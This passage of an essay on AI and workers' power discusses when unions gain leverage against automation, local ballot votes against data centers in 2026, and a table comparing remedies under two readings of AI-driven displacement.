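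### Acting before the losses

Whatever people demand, they have the most leverage before AI can replace them, but job loss is often what prompts them to act. In a simple model of the effect of waiting, the pressure workers can put on employers equals the share of workers ready to strike multiplied by the share of output that still depends on them. The model also assumes that workers become ready to strike only as fast as machines become able to replace them.

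| Share of output machines can produce | Share of workers ready to strike | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% |

Pressure never rises above 25 percent, because too few workers are angry at first, and by the time almost all of them are, employers hardly need them. If a union persuaded half the workers to strike when machines could do only 10 percent of the work, pressure would reach 45 percent. Real workers won't follow this formula, but it suggests that persuading people early may create more pressure than the anger that builds later.

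Several things keep people from acting early. Lovely told McKenzie that almost nobody wants AI to make people obsolete, but that people let the attempt continue because they don't know about it, don't expect it to work or don't think they can stop it. Sterri and Skjelbred say that workers who expect AI to take their next job too may not bother to retrain. The same hopelessness could keep them from joining a union. Jedlička is more hopeful that skilled professionals will organize.

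The screenwriters acted early, and their union helps explain why. It employed people to watch for new threats, and its contract was about to expire, so members had a deadline for deciding what to demand. A short contract lets workers respond to new technology every few years. The dockworkers' contract lasts until September 2030, so it protects their gains for longer, but they might have much less leverage when they next negotiate. The United Auto Workers has asked other unions to let their contracts expire around May 1, 2028, so that they can strike together. Its reasons are broader than AI, but a shared date would also help workers who want to bargain over AI before it can replace them.

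### Votes against data centers

Voters have moved faster than most workers to limit AI. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

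These results are some evidence against Duvenaud's expectation that voters will lack the means to slow automation. He told Wiblin that politicians will promise to protect people's jobs from AI, find no workable way to do it, and disappoint voters at every election. But data centers need land, water, electricity and permits, and local voters can refuse some of these. This power doesn't depend on whether employers need the voters' labor, since a retired teacher's vote counts as much as an electrician's.

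This power is limited, however. A company that 40 towns have turned away can still build in another, and Harwood has fewer than 1,000 people. A translator may lose her job to a model running in another state, where she has no vote. State and federal governments can overrule local ones. If enough places refused, building would become slower and more expensive, but the voters were mostly trying to protect their own towns, not to restrain AI.

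The left disagrees about whether blocking data centers is a good strategy. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centers, which they called a "reasonable pause". Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) answered that blocking data centers was a tempting shortcut, and that the real task was to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. A town can vote to keep a data center out, but it gets no say in what AI companies do elsewhere. Towns could offer to lift their vetoes in exchange for commitments, as unions end strikes in exchange for contract terms. A single town would probably get cheaper electricity, while a national moratorium might win rules about layoffs or safety.

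### Where the two readings agree

People who hold either reading can support the same remedies even though they disagree about the cause. A socialist can support a union contract that keeps people in necessary jobs because it strengthens workers against owners, and someone who fears AI can support it because people keep doing the work. They disagree most about ownership, since a publicly owned company could still make everyone unnecessary, and about a halt to AI, since it would leave today's owners as rich as they are now.

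| Remedy | Extension reading | Displacement reading | Do both support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or worker ownership of AI companies | Yes, it takes power from private owners | Only if the new owners keep people in necessary roles | Partly |
| Cash payments from AI profits | Partly, they replace wages but leave owners in control | No, people depend more on the state and nobody needs them more | No |
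| Individually held shares | Partly, small owners have little say | Partly, owners keep power only if AI obeys them | Partly |
| Spreading AI tools widely | Yes, if workers own the tools | Only while people with AI do better than AI alone | Partly |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Yes, they take money from owners | Yes, they slow replacement | Yes |
| Measures of human influence | Yes, if they show which people have it | Yes | Yes |
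| Required human roles and oversight | Yes, where they give workers leverage | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on AI ownership of assets | They change little, because human owners keep theirs | Yes | No |
| Stronger democratic processes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI delegates for individuals | Only if poor people get good ones too | Yes, if the delegates stay loyal | Partly |
| Research on aligning whole institutions | Only if it covers who owns them | Yes | Partly |
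| Union agreements on AI | Yes, they strengthen workers against owners | Yes, they keep people in necessary roles | Yes |
| A halt to frontier AI development | Partly, it leaves present owners in place | Yes | Partly |
| Local votes on data centers | Yes, as a check on companies | Yes, as a brake on AI | Yes |
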